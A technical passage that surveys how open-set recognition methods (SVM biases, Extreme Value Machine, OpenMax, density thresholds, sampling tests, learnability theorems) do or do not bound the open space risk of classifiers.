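$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2} + b,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for examples of the class and −1 for all others, the weights $\alpha_i$ lie between 0 and a constant $C$, and the machine accepts $x$ if $f(x) > 0$. Far from all the training data, every exponential is close to zero and only the bias $b$ is left. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that the accepted region is bounded if and only if $b$ is negative. (If $b$ is exactly zero, the outcome depends on the training data.)

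The bound is surprisingly tight. At a distance $D$ from the nearest of $m$ positive examples, the positive terms add up to at most $C m\, e^{-\gamma D^2}$, so an accepted point must satisfy

$$D^2 < \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{C m}{|b|}.$$

With $C = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, a thousand positive examples and $b = -0.01$, the classifier accepts only points within 3.4 units of a positive example. Even at $b = -10^{-6}$, it accepts only points within 4.6 units.

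Ordinary training does not always produce a negative bias. When Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained machines to separate one class from all the others, most of the machines had a negative bias, but only about half did when trained on pairs of classes. Their informal explanation is that the examples of many other classes tend to surround the positive class. In a two-dimensional test, one class formed a ring around two others and so had no negatives on its outer side. The machine for that class had a positive bias and accepted an infinite region.

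Here, synthetic unknowns could help secure a real bound. If the explanation is right, generated negatives outside the ring would push the bias down, and one could confirm the result by checking the bias's sign. With a reject class on a ReLU network, the corresponding check covers every direction in the input space.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues control the bias more directly. They add $\lambda b$ to the training objective, so that a larger $\lambda$ favours a lower bias, and they discard any setting that leaves the bias non-negative. They have no proof that a setting chosen on part of the training data will still give a negative bias when the model is trained on all of it. If it doesn't, one has to increase $\lambda$ and retrain, though they never needed to.

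### Balls around the training examples

The Extreme Value Machine gives every training example its own region. For an example $x_i$, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, take half the distance to each of the nearest examples of other classes. They then fit a Weibull distribution, which extreme value theory predicts for the smallest of such distances, and use it to score a new input $x$:

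$$\Psi_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\|x - x_i\|}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right).$$

The scale $\lambda_i$ and the shape $\kappa_i$ come from the fit. The machine accepts $x$ if the score for some training example is at least $\delta$, which means that $x$ lies within

$$\lambda_i\,(-\ln \delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$$

of that example. For instance, $\lambda_i = 2$, $\kappa_i = 3$ and $\delta = 0.1$ give a radius of 2.6. The acceptance region is a finite union of balls, so its volume is finite.

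However, the size of the balls depends on the other classes. If the nearest of these are 1,000 units away, the half-distances, and therefore the radii, are around 500. Every trained machine has a finite risk, but no bound fixed in advance holds for all of them. Synthetic unknowns close to the known classes could be treated as an extra class, which would normally shrink the balls.

Extreme value theory alone doesn't bound open space risk. Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that PISVM, which fits a Weibull distribution to the scores of an RBF SVM, can accept an infinite region if the bias falls within the range of scores used for the fit. The Extreme Value Machine guarantees a bound because it applies its formula to a distance that grows in every direction.

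In their main experiment, on photographs from ImageNet, Rudd and colleagues represented each image as a vector of 4,096 activations from a deep network. Euclidean distance performed poorly on these vectors, so they used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. A rule that accepts everything within a certain angle of a training example accepts a cone, which extends to infinity and has infinite volume. The version that worked well on deep features therefore has no guarantee of bounded open space risk in that feature space.

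### OpenMax and its proof

OpenMax applies the same kind of Weibull score to the logits of a trained network. For each class, Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, average the logit vectors of the correctly classified training examples, measure each example's distance from that average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 in the main experiments). For a new input, let $F_i$ be the fitted probability that a member of class $i$ would lie closer to the class average than the input does. $F_i$ rises from 0 to 1 with distance.

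The method then reduces the largest $\alpha$ logits. The logit $v_i$ with rank $i$ gets the weight

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_i,$$

and the amounts removed go to a new logit for "unknown":

$$\hat v_i = \omega_i v_i, \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_i (1 - \omega_i)\, v_i.$$

Softmax turns the revised logits into probabilities. The classifier rejects the input if "unknown" comes out on top or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The published algorithm has $e^{-(\cdot)}$ in the place of $F_i$, so its unknown score would fade with distance. This is presumably a misprint, because the accompanying text calls the term the cumulative Weibull probability.)

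Bendale and Boult's proof that the risk is bounded starts from $F_i$, which increases with distance from the class average. Its complement therefore decreases with distance and can serve as a CAP score. They treat the OpenMax output as a monotonic transformation of such scores and apply their earlier theorem on sums. They conclude that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" manages open space risk, as measured in the space of logit vectors.

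The weak step is the one from the Weibull scores to the final probabilities. OpenMax multiplies a bounded weight by a logit that can grow without limit, then normalises, and the theorem on sums covers neither operation. Take three classes with $\alpha = 3$ and an input far from all the class averages, where every $F_i$ is about 1. The weights are then 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the logits are $(t, -2t, -3t)$, the revised ones are

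$$\left(\tfrac{t}{3},\, -\tfrac{4t}{3},\, -3t\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat v_0 = \tfrac{2t}{3} - \tfrac{2t}{3} = 0.$$

At $t = 30$, the first class has a probability of 0.99995, which tends to 1 as $t$ grows. Slightly different logits give the same result, so OpenMax accepts a cone of logit vectors with infinite volume. This happens because the negative logits cancel the amount that "unknown" gains from the leading class. If all the logits were positive, "unknown" would normally have the highest probability.

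A simpler rule does have the guarantee. Before introducing OpenMax, Bendale and Boult considered rejecting any input that is too extreme under the Weibull model of its predicted class. This rule accepts inputs only within a single ball around each class average. They preferred OpenMax because an absolute cutoff is hard to calibrate without knowing the unknown classes. They also mentioned that cosine distance alone lacks the compact abating property, and they combined it with Euclidean distance in their main experiments.

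### Does G-OpenMax inherit the guarantee?

G-OpenMax, which mixes class labels to generate synthetic unknowns, keeps OpenMax's Weibull step but scores the unknown class differently. Ge and colleagues train a network with one extra output for the generated images and fit a Weibull model to that class too. The method reduces the largest logits as OpenMax does, but it doesn't add the amounts removed to the unknown class, which already has its own logit.

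The reject logit is therefore reduced in the same way as the others. An input far from the known classes is usually also far from the average of the synthetic unknowns, so if the reject logit is among the largest, that distance reduces it too. Suppose there are two known classes and $\alpha = 2$, the value Ge and colleagues used for handwritten digits in some of their tests. If the logits of an extremely distant input are $t$ for one known class and $-t$ for the other two outputs, the revised values are $t/2$, $-t$ and $-t$. The probability of that known class tends to 1 as $t$ grows. With the formula as printed, the weights return to 1 for very distant inputs, which leaves an ordinary softmax with a reject class.

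The form of G-OpenMax's decision rule therefore doesn't bound the risk, even in logit space. One could add a bound there by accepting an input only if the network scores a known class highest and the logits lie within a fixed distance of that class's average. The accepted region would then fit inside the balls around the averages, and the synthetic unknowns could only shrink it.

### From feature space back to inputs

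A bound in logit space does not establish which inputs the classifier accepts. Bendale and Boult argue that the risk should be measured in feature space. An adversarial image, altered almost invisibly so that the network mislabels it, lies very close to a training image in pixel space, and they hope to find a layer in which it is an outlier. Their argument about errors is reasonable, but a bound in feature space does not automatically hold in pixel space.

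Suppose inputs are points in the plane and the only feature is the first coordinate, $x_1$. A classifier that accepts $|x_1| \le 1$ accepts an interval of length 2 in feature space but an infinite strip in the plane, including the point (0, 1,000,000). *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) raises the same objection to the slab that the 1-vs-set machine accepts, which is also unbounded.

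Bendale and Boult proved a theorem about projections that seems to rule this out. The theorem assumes that all of open space lies within a ball of radius $r_o$. For a projection from $n$ dimensions to $m$, the bound on the accepted volume contains the factor $(2r_o)^{n-m}$. For the strip, this factor is $2r_o$, which grows without limit as the ball grows. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that a non-zero risk in the projected space can grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

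If the projected risk is exactly zero, the bound stays at zero for a ball of any size. But this follows from defining the projected open space as the projections of all points in open space. In the plane, points high above the training data are in open space and project onto the same values of $x_1$ as the data, so a classifier with zero projected risk could not accept any interval of $x_1$.

ReLU networks can lose the bound in the same way. A single ReLU unit maps every negative number to zero, so a rule that accepts features near zero accepts an infinite half-line of inputs. For the bound to carry over, the features have to grow in every direction. We can check this by setting the biases to zero, as with the reject class. If the remaining features are non-zero in every direction, their size grows at least in proportion to $\|x\|$ far from the origin, and only a bounded set of inputs can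 map into a bounded region of feature space. A single feature can be enough. In the plane, $|x_1| + |x_2|$, which four ReLU units can compute, is large for every distant point.

### Thresholding a density

A density model gives a bound directly in the input space. Let $p$ be any probability density and let $A$ be the set of points where $p(x) \ge t$. Then

$$1 \ge \int_A p(x)\,dx \ge t \cdot \mathrm{vol}(A),$$

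so the accepted volume is at most $1/t$. This holds for every normalised density, including one that fits the data terribly. If $t$ is fixed in advance, so is the limit on the volume.

The same argument works for counting images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and at 8 bits per value there are $2^{24576}$ such images. It is customary to score an image by $-\log_2 P(x)$ divided by 3,072, in bits per value, where lower means more probable. A classifier that accepts every image with a score of at most 3.5 requires $P(x) \ge 2^{-10752}$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most $2^{10752}$ images can qualify, which is a fraction of

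$$2^{10752 - 24576} = 2^{-13824} \approx 10^{-4161}$$

of all images. By the standards of open space risk, this is an extraordinarily strict rule.

It is also nearly useless against some unknown classes. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used the model to score the test images of SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

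| Training data | Images scored | Average bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

The model assigned a far higher likelihood to the SVHN house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained to model. The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits for a whole image. The whole SVHN histogram was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. A threshold loose enough to accept most CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore also accept most of the house numbers.

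There is no contradiction with the bound. The $2^{10752}$ images that could pass are a negligible share of all images, but they vastly outnumber all the photographs anyone has ever taken, so there is ample room among them for house numbers. (These models learn from images with a little added noise. The noise does not spoil the count, because the average log-density over the noise is at most the log-probability of the original 8-bit image.)

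Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in two other kinds of density model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. A model trained on SVHN, though, did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10. They first suspected that the cause was the factor by which a flow stretches volume, which was larger for SVHN. But when they trained a version of Glow in which this factor is the same for every image, SVHN still received higher density. They attribute the gap in such models to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

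This failure need not come from imperfect training, since Le Lan and Dinh's later result applies even to a perfect density. Better models might correct particular failures like this one, but they would not change the $1/t$ bound.

### A quadratic term in the reject logit

A ReLU network with a reject class needs only a small change to get a bound on its accepted volume. Replace the reject logit $f_0(x)$ with

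$$f_0(x) + c\,\|x\|^2$$

for some positive constant $c$. Because the network is piecewise affine, the lead of the best known class over the original reject logit can grow at most in proportion to distance:

$$\max_k f_k(x) - f_0(x) \le a + b\|x\|.$$

A quadratic function eventually overtakes any such line. The classifier can accept $x$ only while $c\|x\|^2 < a + b\|x\|$, that is, while

$$\|x\| < \frac{b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4ac}}{2c}.$$

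With $a = 5$, $b = 2$ and $c = 0.01$, the rule accepts no point beyond a radius of 202.5. This bound holds wherever the training samples lie, as long as $a$ and $b$ stay within those values.

To fix the radius in advance, one has to limit $a$ and $b$ as well as choose $c$. One can compute a valid $b$ from the weights by multiplying the largest stretch factors of all the layers, since this product limits how fast any logit can change. This estimate is usually far too high, which makes the radius far too large. If $b$ is 1,000 and $c$ is still 0.01, the radius is about 100,000.

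A finite risk can still be large. Adding $0.01x^2$ to rejector B's margin makes the accepted outer region finite, but the rule then rejects known examples at 12, where the margin rises from −1 to 0.44. With a smaller coefficient, $c = 0.001$, the rule accepts all the known examples, but it also accepts everything with $|x|$ between about 19.4 and 981. $R_{\text{near}}$ is then about 166, roughly the same as for the original rejector inside $[-1000, 1000]$, but it no longer grows as the interval widens.

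Because the quadratic term limits the accepted region to a ball, synthetic unknowns only have to tighten the boundary inside it. For example, a negative at 30 would count against rejector B as it stands. Including the term during training also helps, because the network can then adjust its other weights to keep accepting the known examples.

In high dimensions, the ball still encloses an enormous volume. For images with 784 pixel values, a ball of radius 202.5 has about $10^{1024}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 10. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no image is farther than 28 from the origin, so a bound of 202.5 excludes no possible image.

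### Comparing two densities

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, get a similar effect by combining a classifier with two density models. One density, $p(x \mid i)$, describes the known data, and the other, $p(x \mid o)$, describes outliers. Far from the known data, Hein's earlier theorem makes the softmax of an ordinary ReLU network overconfident. Meinke and Hein leave the network alone and change how its output becomes a probability:

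$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(y \mid x, i)\,\hat p(x \mid i) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,\hat p(x \mid o)}{\hat p(x \mid i) + \lambda\,\hat p(x \mid o)}.$$

Here $\hat p(y \mid x, i)$ is the network's softmax output, $M$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of outliers to known inputs, which they set to 1. Where the known data are much more likely than outliers, the result is close to the softmax output. Where outliers are much more likely, every class gets a probability close to $1/M$.

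Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians. Meinke and Hein, citing results by Nalisnick and colleagues, chose these because they found no direct way to control how flows and other deep density models behave far from the data. If every Gaussian in the outlier mixture is wider than every Gaussian in the mixture for the known data, the theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/M$.

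In one dimension, let both densities be single Gaussians centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the known data and 2 for outliers. The ratio of the known density to the outlier density is

$$2\,e^{-3x^2/8}.$$

With ten classes, a network that assigns probability 1 to one class gets a final confidence of 0.70 at $x = 0$ and 0.104 at $x = 4$. A classifier that requires a confidence above 0.5 accepts nothing beyond $|x| = 1.56$, whatever the logits are. If the widths are swapped, the ratio grows with distance and the guarantee fails.

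The logarithm of that ratio is quadratic in $x$, so this method works for the same reason as the quadratic reject logit. It also has the same weakness. The distance in the theorem goes to infinity as the widths of the two kinds of Gaussian approach each other, so a bound fixed in advance would need a minimum gap between the widths.

The outliers in their experiments were real images from a collection of 80 million small photographs. The theorem does not depend on where the outliers come from, so the guarantee would also hold if the second mixture were fitted to synthetic unknowns or random noise, as long as the widths satisfy the condition. Different outliers would change the size and shape of the accepted region but not whether it is bounded.

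Meinke and Hein also derive a limit on the confidence throughout a ball, using the highest density that the known data can have there and the lowest that outliers can have. They took images of uniform noise and found balls around them in which their own classifier provably stayed below a confidence of $1.1/M$. They then searched the same balls for images that would fool other detection methods. Those methods gave low confidence to the noise images themselves, but the search found undesirably confident predictions nearby, and each of the other methods failed on at least one dataset. (ODIN, which rescales the softmax, could return low confidence for everything at some settings, so its low values were not informative.) Low confidence on a noise sample is therefore weak evidence of low confidence immediately around it, even though all the methods had used the collection of 80 million photographs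 for training or calibration.

### What an "indirect" bound limits

Some methods are meant to limit open space risk without such a rule. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* claims an indirect bound, but the bound limits only distances between training examples, so rejector B could satisfy it.

Methods based on reciprocal points, introduced in 2020, represent each class by a learned point that stands for everything outside the class. A penalty keeps the distance between that point and the class's training examples close to a learned value. This again limits only the features of the training examples, so a new input far from all the data can have features outside that range. The penalty has no effect on such an input unless the decision rule rejects it for being outside the range. A rule that rejected everything outside a bounded part of feature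 space would give a bound in that space, but the bound would come from the rule's cutoff rather than the penalty.

A margin between training examples can limit the accepted region if something also limits how fast the network's output changes. Suppose the reject logit leads by $m$ at a synthetic unknown, and this lead changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The classifier must then reject every point closer than $m/L$ to that sample. In the example with the mirrored clusters, the farthest synthetic unknown is at 16, where rejector B has a margin of 3, and the slope never exceeds 1. Rejector B must therefore reject points between 16 and 19, and it begins to accept at 19. Each additional sample guarantees rejection only in a ball of finite size, so enough samples could cover a bounded space but never an unbounded one.

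## Bounding the risk by sampling the whole space

In a bounded space, samples can limit open space risk without covering the whole space. If we draw points at random from the whole space, the fraction that the classifier accepts estimates the share of the volume it accepts. The points have to come from a reference distribution, which is fixed and chosen without regard to the known classes, such as the uniform distribution on a box. These points can serve as training negatives or as test points.

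### Negatives from a reference distribution

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out what a classifier learns when its negatives come from a reference distribution $\mu$. Let $h(x)$ be the density of the known data at $x$ divided by the density of $\mu$ there. Give the known examples a total weight of $1/(1+\rho)$ in training and the negatives the remaining $\rho/(1+\rho)$, for some positive number $\rho$. The probability that a training example at $x$ is a known one is then

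$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{h(x)}{h(x) + \rho},$$

which exceeds one half exactly where $h(x) > \rho$. The best possible classifier therefore accepts the region where the known data are more than $\rho$ times as dense as the reference distribution.

For example, let the known data be normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and draw the negatives uniformly from $[-100, 100]$. With equal weights, $\rho$ is 1 and the best classifier accepts the interval $[7.04, 12.96]$. Raising $\rho$ to 10 shrinks the interval to $[7.96, 12.04]$. A larger box widens the interval because it spreads the negatives more thinly. On $[-1000, 1000]$ with equal weights, the classifier accepts $[6.34, 13.66]$.

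The earlier bound for thresholded densities also limits the size of the accepted region here, even though the classifier never has to compute a density. The region's probability under $\mu$ is less than $1/\rho$, so if $\mu$ is uniform, the region fills less than $1/\rho$ of the box.

A trained classifier only approximates the best one. Steinwart and colleagues proved that as a classifier's error rate on this task approaches the minimum, the share of $\mu$ on which it disagrees with the best classifier goes to zero. They also proved that the error rate of a suitable support vector machine approaches this minimum as the sample grows, if the input space is closed and bounded.

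They tested such a machine on ten-dimensional synthetic data, training it with 1,000 known examples and 2,000 uniform negatives. It usually ranked just behind methods that fit Gaussians, which had an advantage because the data were roughly Gaussian. A one-class machine trained without negatives did clearly worse when $\rho$ was small. On 12 features of a computer's network traffic, the machine trained with uniform negatives matched a mixture of Gaussians and beat the one-class machine at nearly all values of $\rho$. Uniform negatives can therefore work well in about ten dimensions.

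Steinwart and colleagues stress that their justification for artificial negatives holds only for this sampling plan and for suitably adjusted classifiers. The theorem also does not constrain regions where $\mu$ has zero probability. If the negatives come from a generator whose outputs lie on a thin surface, those regions make up almost the entire space.

### What 3,000 rejected samples prove

However someone trained a classifier, random draws can test it afterwards. Suppose that it accepts none of 3,000 fresh points drawn uniformly from a box. If it accepted more than 0.1% of the box, each draw would have had a chance above 0.001 of landing in the accepted part, and the chance of missing it every time would have been below

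$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497.$$

So with 95% confidence, the classifier accepts at most about 0.1% of the box. In general, if the classifier accepts none of $n$ draws, the limit is about $3/n$.

A useful classifier has to accept the part of the box near the known data, so the test should count only acceptances in open space. In the example with two mirrored clusters, the known data fill 12 of the 2,000 units in $[-1000, 1000]$, and about 18 of the 3,000 draws would land there. If the classifier accepts none of the other draws, it accepts at most about 2 units of open space. If it also accepts all the space near the data, $R_{\text{near}}$ is at most 2/12, or 0.17. Rejector B, which accepts almost the entire interval, would almost certainly fail on the first draw.

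This bound assumes nothing about the classifier's smoothness, its architecture or the unknown classes, and the 5% chance of error comes only from the random sampling. It also holds for a classifier trained on synthetic unknowns. One could train on them, run the test and, if the classifier fails, use a rule that accepts only points within $r$ of a training example instead. In at least 95% of runs, the open space accepted by the resulting classifier would make up no more than 0.1% of the box, a limit fixed before training.

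The test points must not have been used in training, because a flexible network could learn to reject 3,000 particular points and accept everything between them. Testing 100 classifiers on the same 3,000 points and keeping one that passes also weakens the result. The limit at 95% confidence then rises to about 0.25% of the box, because any of the 100 could have passed by luck.

### Too small a share to find

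In high dimensions, 0.1% of a box is vastly larger than the space near the data. Balls of radius 1 around 60,000 digit images fill at most about $4 \times 10^{-649}$ of the cube of possible images, so a classifier that passes the test could still have an $R_{\text{near}}$ of $10^{645}$. Showing that $R_{\text{near}}$ is at most 1,000 would take around $10^{646}$ draws.

A rule that accepts every 784-pixel image whose average pixel value is below 0.4 or above 0.6, and rejects the rest, would almost certainly pass the test even with a trillion draws. A uniformly drawn image looks like static, and its average is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the rule accepts less than $10^{-20}$ of the cube. Yet it accepts a blank image and practically every letter written in thin white strokes on black. The bound on the rule's volume is correct, but uniform draws essentially never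 reach the part of the cube that contains the images people produce.

The same problem affects training. Negatives sampled uniformly from a cube of images all look like static, so a network can learn to reject them by detecting static, without learning anything about the boundary between digits and letters.

### Why the test fails on unbounded space

An unbounded space has no uniform distribution, so any reference distribution must thin out towards infinity. Take a normal distribution centred at zero with a standard deviation of 5. The region $|x| > 19$, most of what rejector B wrongly accepts, has infinite length but a probability of only about 0.00014. The chance that 3,000 draws all miss it is

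$$(1 - 0.000145)^{3000} \approx 0.65.$$

So about two times in three, the test would find no fault with a classifier that accepts an infinite stretch of open space.

About 21,000 draws would find this region with 95% probability, but the accepted region could just as well start farther out. The region $|x| > 50$ is also infinitely long, and its probability is about $10^{-23}$. A distribution with heavier tails has the same problem farther out. Under a Cauchy distribution with scale 5, the region $|x| > 19$ has a probability of 0.16 and would be easy to find. But the region beyond a million has a probability of about 0.000003, and 3,000 draws would miss it 99% of the time.

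For any sampling distribution, the probability of the region beyond radius $R$ goes to zero as $R$ grows, while its volume stays infinite. So for any number of draws, there is a region of infinite volume that they will probably miss.

With a ReLU network, we can sample directions instead of points. If we set the biases to zero, the network's output for a direction gives the long-run slope of each logit in that direction. Suppose we draw 3,000 directions at random and the reject logit has the largest slope in all of them. We can then be 95% confident that it has the largest slope in at least 99.9% of directions, so the accepted share of a ball tends to at most 0.1% as the ball grows. But a cone containing 0.1% of all directions still has infinite volume, so $R_{\text{near}}$ may still be unbounded.

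### Weighting by the generator's density

Synthetic unknowns are not spread evenly over the space, but we can correct for this if we know how likely the generator was to produce each one. If the generator has density $g$ and the classifier accepts the region $A$, then

$$\mathrm{vol}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}_A(x)}{g(x)}\right],$$

provided that $g$ is positive throughout $A$. Each accepted sample counts in inverse proportion to its density, so a sample from a rarely visited place stands for a lot of space.

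Some generators can compute this density. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić, 2020) trains a flow model as the generator, together with the classifier. Two opposing losses push the generator's samples towards the border of the known data. The paper does not weight these samples, but they could be weighted because a flow model can compute the density of each one. An ordinary generative adversarial network would not allow this weighting, because its outputs lie on a surface of zero volume and so have no density in the image space.

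Weighting can give a valid bound wherever the density $g$ stays above some minimum $g_{\min}$. If the classifier accepts none of 3,000 fresh samples, the accepted region has a probability of at most about 0.001 under $g$, so the accepted volume in that part of the space is at most about $0.001/g_{\min}$. For the normal distribution with standard deviation 5, this limits the accepted length between −10 and 10 to about 0.09. Between −20 and 20, the limit is about 37, which is almost the full length of 40.

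Farther out, the estimate is still correct on average but varies widely. For a classifier that accepts everything beyond 19, the expected value in the formula is infinite, as it should be. But with 3,000 samples, the estimate is zero about 65% of the time, because no sample lands there. A single sample at 19 would add about 5.7 units to the estimated length, and one at 25 would add about 1,100.

For images, the weights vary far more. The flow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on photographs gave images of house numbers a higher density than photographs, by about 3,300 bits per image on average. A typical photograph would therefore have around $10^{994}$ times the weight of a typical house number, and the few samples with the lowest density would determine the estimate.

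Knowing $g$ helps more if the decision rule also uses it. When the negatives come from $g$, the classifier's output estimates $h/(h+\rho)$, where $h$ is the ratio of the known data's density to $g$. We can solve for $h$, cap the estimate at some number $M$, multiply it by $g(x)$ and accept $x$ only if the product is at least $t$. Every accepted point then has $g(x) \ge t/M$, so by the bound for thresholded densities, the accepted volume is at most $M/t$.

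This holds even on unbounded space, no matter how badly the ratio was learned. With the normal distribution above, $M = 20$ and $t = 0.01$, the rule accepts nothing beyond 15.9. As with the decision rules discussed earlier, though, the bound comes from the form of the rule, and the synthetic unknowns only help to learn the ratio.

### Expected error instead of volume

Other theoretical work tries to limit the error rate on unknown inputs instead of measuring volume, which requires an assumption about where those inputs fall. Steinwart and colleagues already noted the difficulty when anomalies are a real but unlabelled class. Their method then gives the best classifier only if $\mu$ is the actual distribution of that class and $\rho$ matches how common it is, and users have to guess both. A classifier can therefore be nearly perfect at finding where the data are concentrated and poor at detecting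 the hidden class.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, made the guess explicit. They treat all unknown classes as one and measure a classifier $f$ by

$$R^{\alpha}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{known}}(f) + \alpha\,R_{\text{unknown}}(f),$$

where the two terms are its expected losses on known and unknown inputs and $\alpha$ is the weight of the unknowns. Since no real unknowns are available in training, they use auxiliary samples from a chosen distribution, such as the uniform one, and count those outside the known data as unknown. Switching from real to auxiliary unknowns changes $R^{\alpha}$ by at most

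$$\alpha\,(d + \Lambda).$$

Here $d$ measures how much $f$'s disagreement with other classifiers in the same family differs between the two kinds of unknowns, and $\Lambda$ is the smallest total loss that any single classifier in the family can have on both kinds. Both quantities depend on the real unknowns, so known-class data cannot show that they are small.

The gap disappears under stronger assumptions. The main one is that some classifier in the family separates known from unknown perfectly everywhere in the space. The auxiliary samples must also be able to fall anywhere real inputs can. A classifier that makes no errors on the auxiliary unknowns then makes none on real unknowns, however those are distributed.

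A designer can ensure coverage of a bounded space by sampling all of it. But perfect separation requires that no unknown class overlap with a known one, and data from the known classes cannot show whether that is true. For example, a training set of dogs could lack photographs of wolves because wolves look different or because nobody photographed any.

Even under these assumptions, a classifier with a small error on auxiliary unknowns may still have a large error on real ones. If all the real unknowns fall in 0.1% of the box and the classifier accepts exactly that part, its error is 0.1% on uniform unknowns and 100% on real ones. Fang and colleagues prove that the excess error shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples, but under their definition of learnability, the required sample size can depend on the distribution, including that of the unknown classes. No one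 can therefore determine from the known data whether $n$ is large enough.

Their algorithm, AOSR, draws three auxiliary samples for every training example. It draws them in a network's feature space rather than in pixel space, where nearly all samples would be noise. It then estimates which samples resemble known data and trains a classifier with a reject class. In a two-dimensional test with uniformly distributed unknowns, its accuracy was close to 100% with about 15,000 training examples. This confirms the theory in a case designed to satisfy its assumption. With images, covering the feature space uniformly doesn't help if the network maps an unknown input to the same features as a known one.

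Fang and colleagues leave open how to prove similar results for methods that generate unknowns. The theoretical analysis in Du's thesis covers a method that finds candidate outliers in unlabelled data "in the wild", which can contain real examples of the unknown classes. It does not cover VOS or Dream-OOD.

### When learning from known classes is possible

Other researchers have studied whether any algorithm could succeed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, defines a problem as learnable if some algorithm that sees only known-class data approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers can achieve. The same rate must hold for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

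If every combination is possible, no algorithm can do this, apart from trivial cases. Suppose that known inputs are spread evenly between 8 and 12, and unknown inputs between 9 and 10. The best rule rejects inputs between 9 and 10 if more than 20% of all inputs are unknown, and accepts them if fewer are. The known-class examples look the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on them must sometimes choose wrongly.

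Even when known and unknown inputs never overlap, an ordinary network may be unable to learn to separate them. A network of fixed size can represent only boundaries of limited complexity. If known and unknown inputs alternate more finely than those boundaries can follow, the network must misclassify some of them, and the best compromise again depends on how common the unknowns are. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that the problem without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

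Digital images technically meet this condition. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels. But with a single known class, the family of classifiers must then contain almost every way of dividing the images into known and unknown. Without further assumptions, an algorithm could do little better than memorise the known images, and for some distributions it would need a number of examples comparable to the number of possible images.

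A more encouraging theorem applies to a finite list of possible known distributions in a bounded space. Learning is then possible exactly when, for each known distribution, a single classifier is nearly the best for every unknown distribution that might occur with it. This condition restricts which unknowns can occur, so examples of known classes cannot confirm it.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any classifier and relax the demand on the sample size. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a fixed number of examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but nobody can limit the number in advance. Their results all assume that the known and unknown distributions have disjoint supports. (The support is the smallest closed region that contains all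 of a distribution's probability.) Even the weaker kind of learning is impossible if this is the only assumption, but it becomes possible with some additions:

| Additional assumption | Learnable? | Could known-class data verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns lie farther than $\tau$ from the known support | Yes; uniformly if the known support has limited size | No, it concerns the unknowns |
| The known density is smooth to a stated degree | Yes; uniformly if the known support has limited size | No, though tightly bunched examples could contradict it |
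| The unknown density is smooth to a stated degree | Yes; uniformly if the known support has limited size | No, it concerns the unknowns |
| The known support is convex and the known data have a density | Yes, but not uniformly | No, though a large gap in the data would cast doubt on it |

The learner for the first row accepts a point only if no unknown could be there, given the examples so far. With a minimum separation of $\tau$, it accepts every point within $\tau$ of a training example. If the radius $r$ that defines open space is at least $\tau$, the learner also has zero open space risk. It accepts no unknowns, so its only errors are rejections of known inputs, which become rarer as more examples arrive. In high dimensions, it can need a very large number of examples before these errors become rare, because the number of balls of radius $\tau$ needed to cover the known data can grow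 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If the known support is assumed to be convex, the same principle leads to accepting the convex hull of the training examples. This is sensible for one compact cluster, but if there are two clusters with an unknown class between them, the assumption fails and the hull would accept the unknown class. The learner uses no negative examples in either case, because the assumption replaces the information that examples of unknown classes would have given.

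### Unknowns spread evenly over all directions

*Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) derives an error bound from an assumption about directions in feature space. Its classifier gives each of $C$ known classes a fixed prototype point. The prototypes are equally far from the origin and sum to zero. For a new input, the classifier divides the distance to the nearest prototype by the average distance to the others, and accepts the input if the ratio is at most $\theta$. For any $\theta$ below 1, the accepted region fits inside finitely many balls, so the rule itself bounds the region's volume in feature space, whatever the unknowns are.

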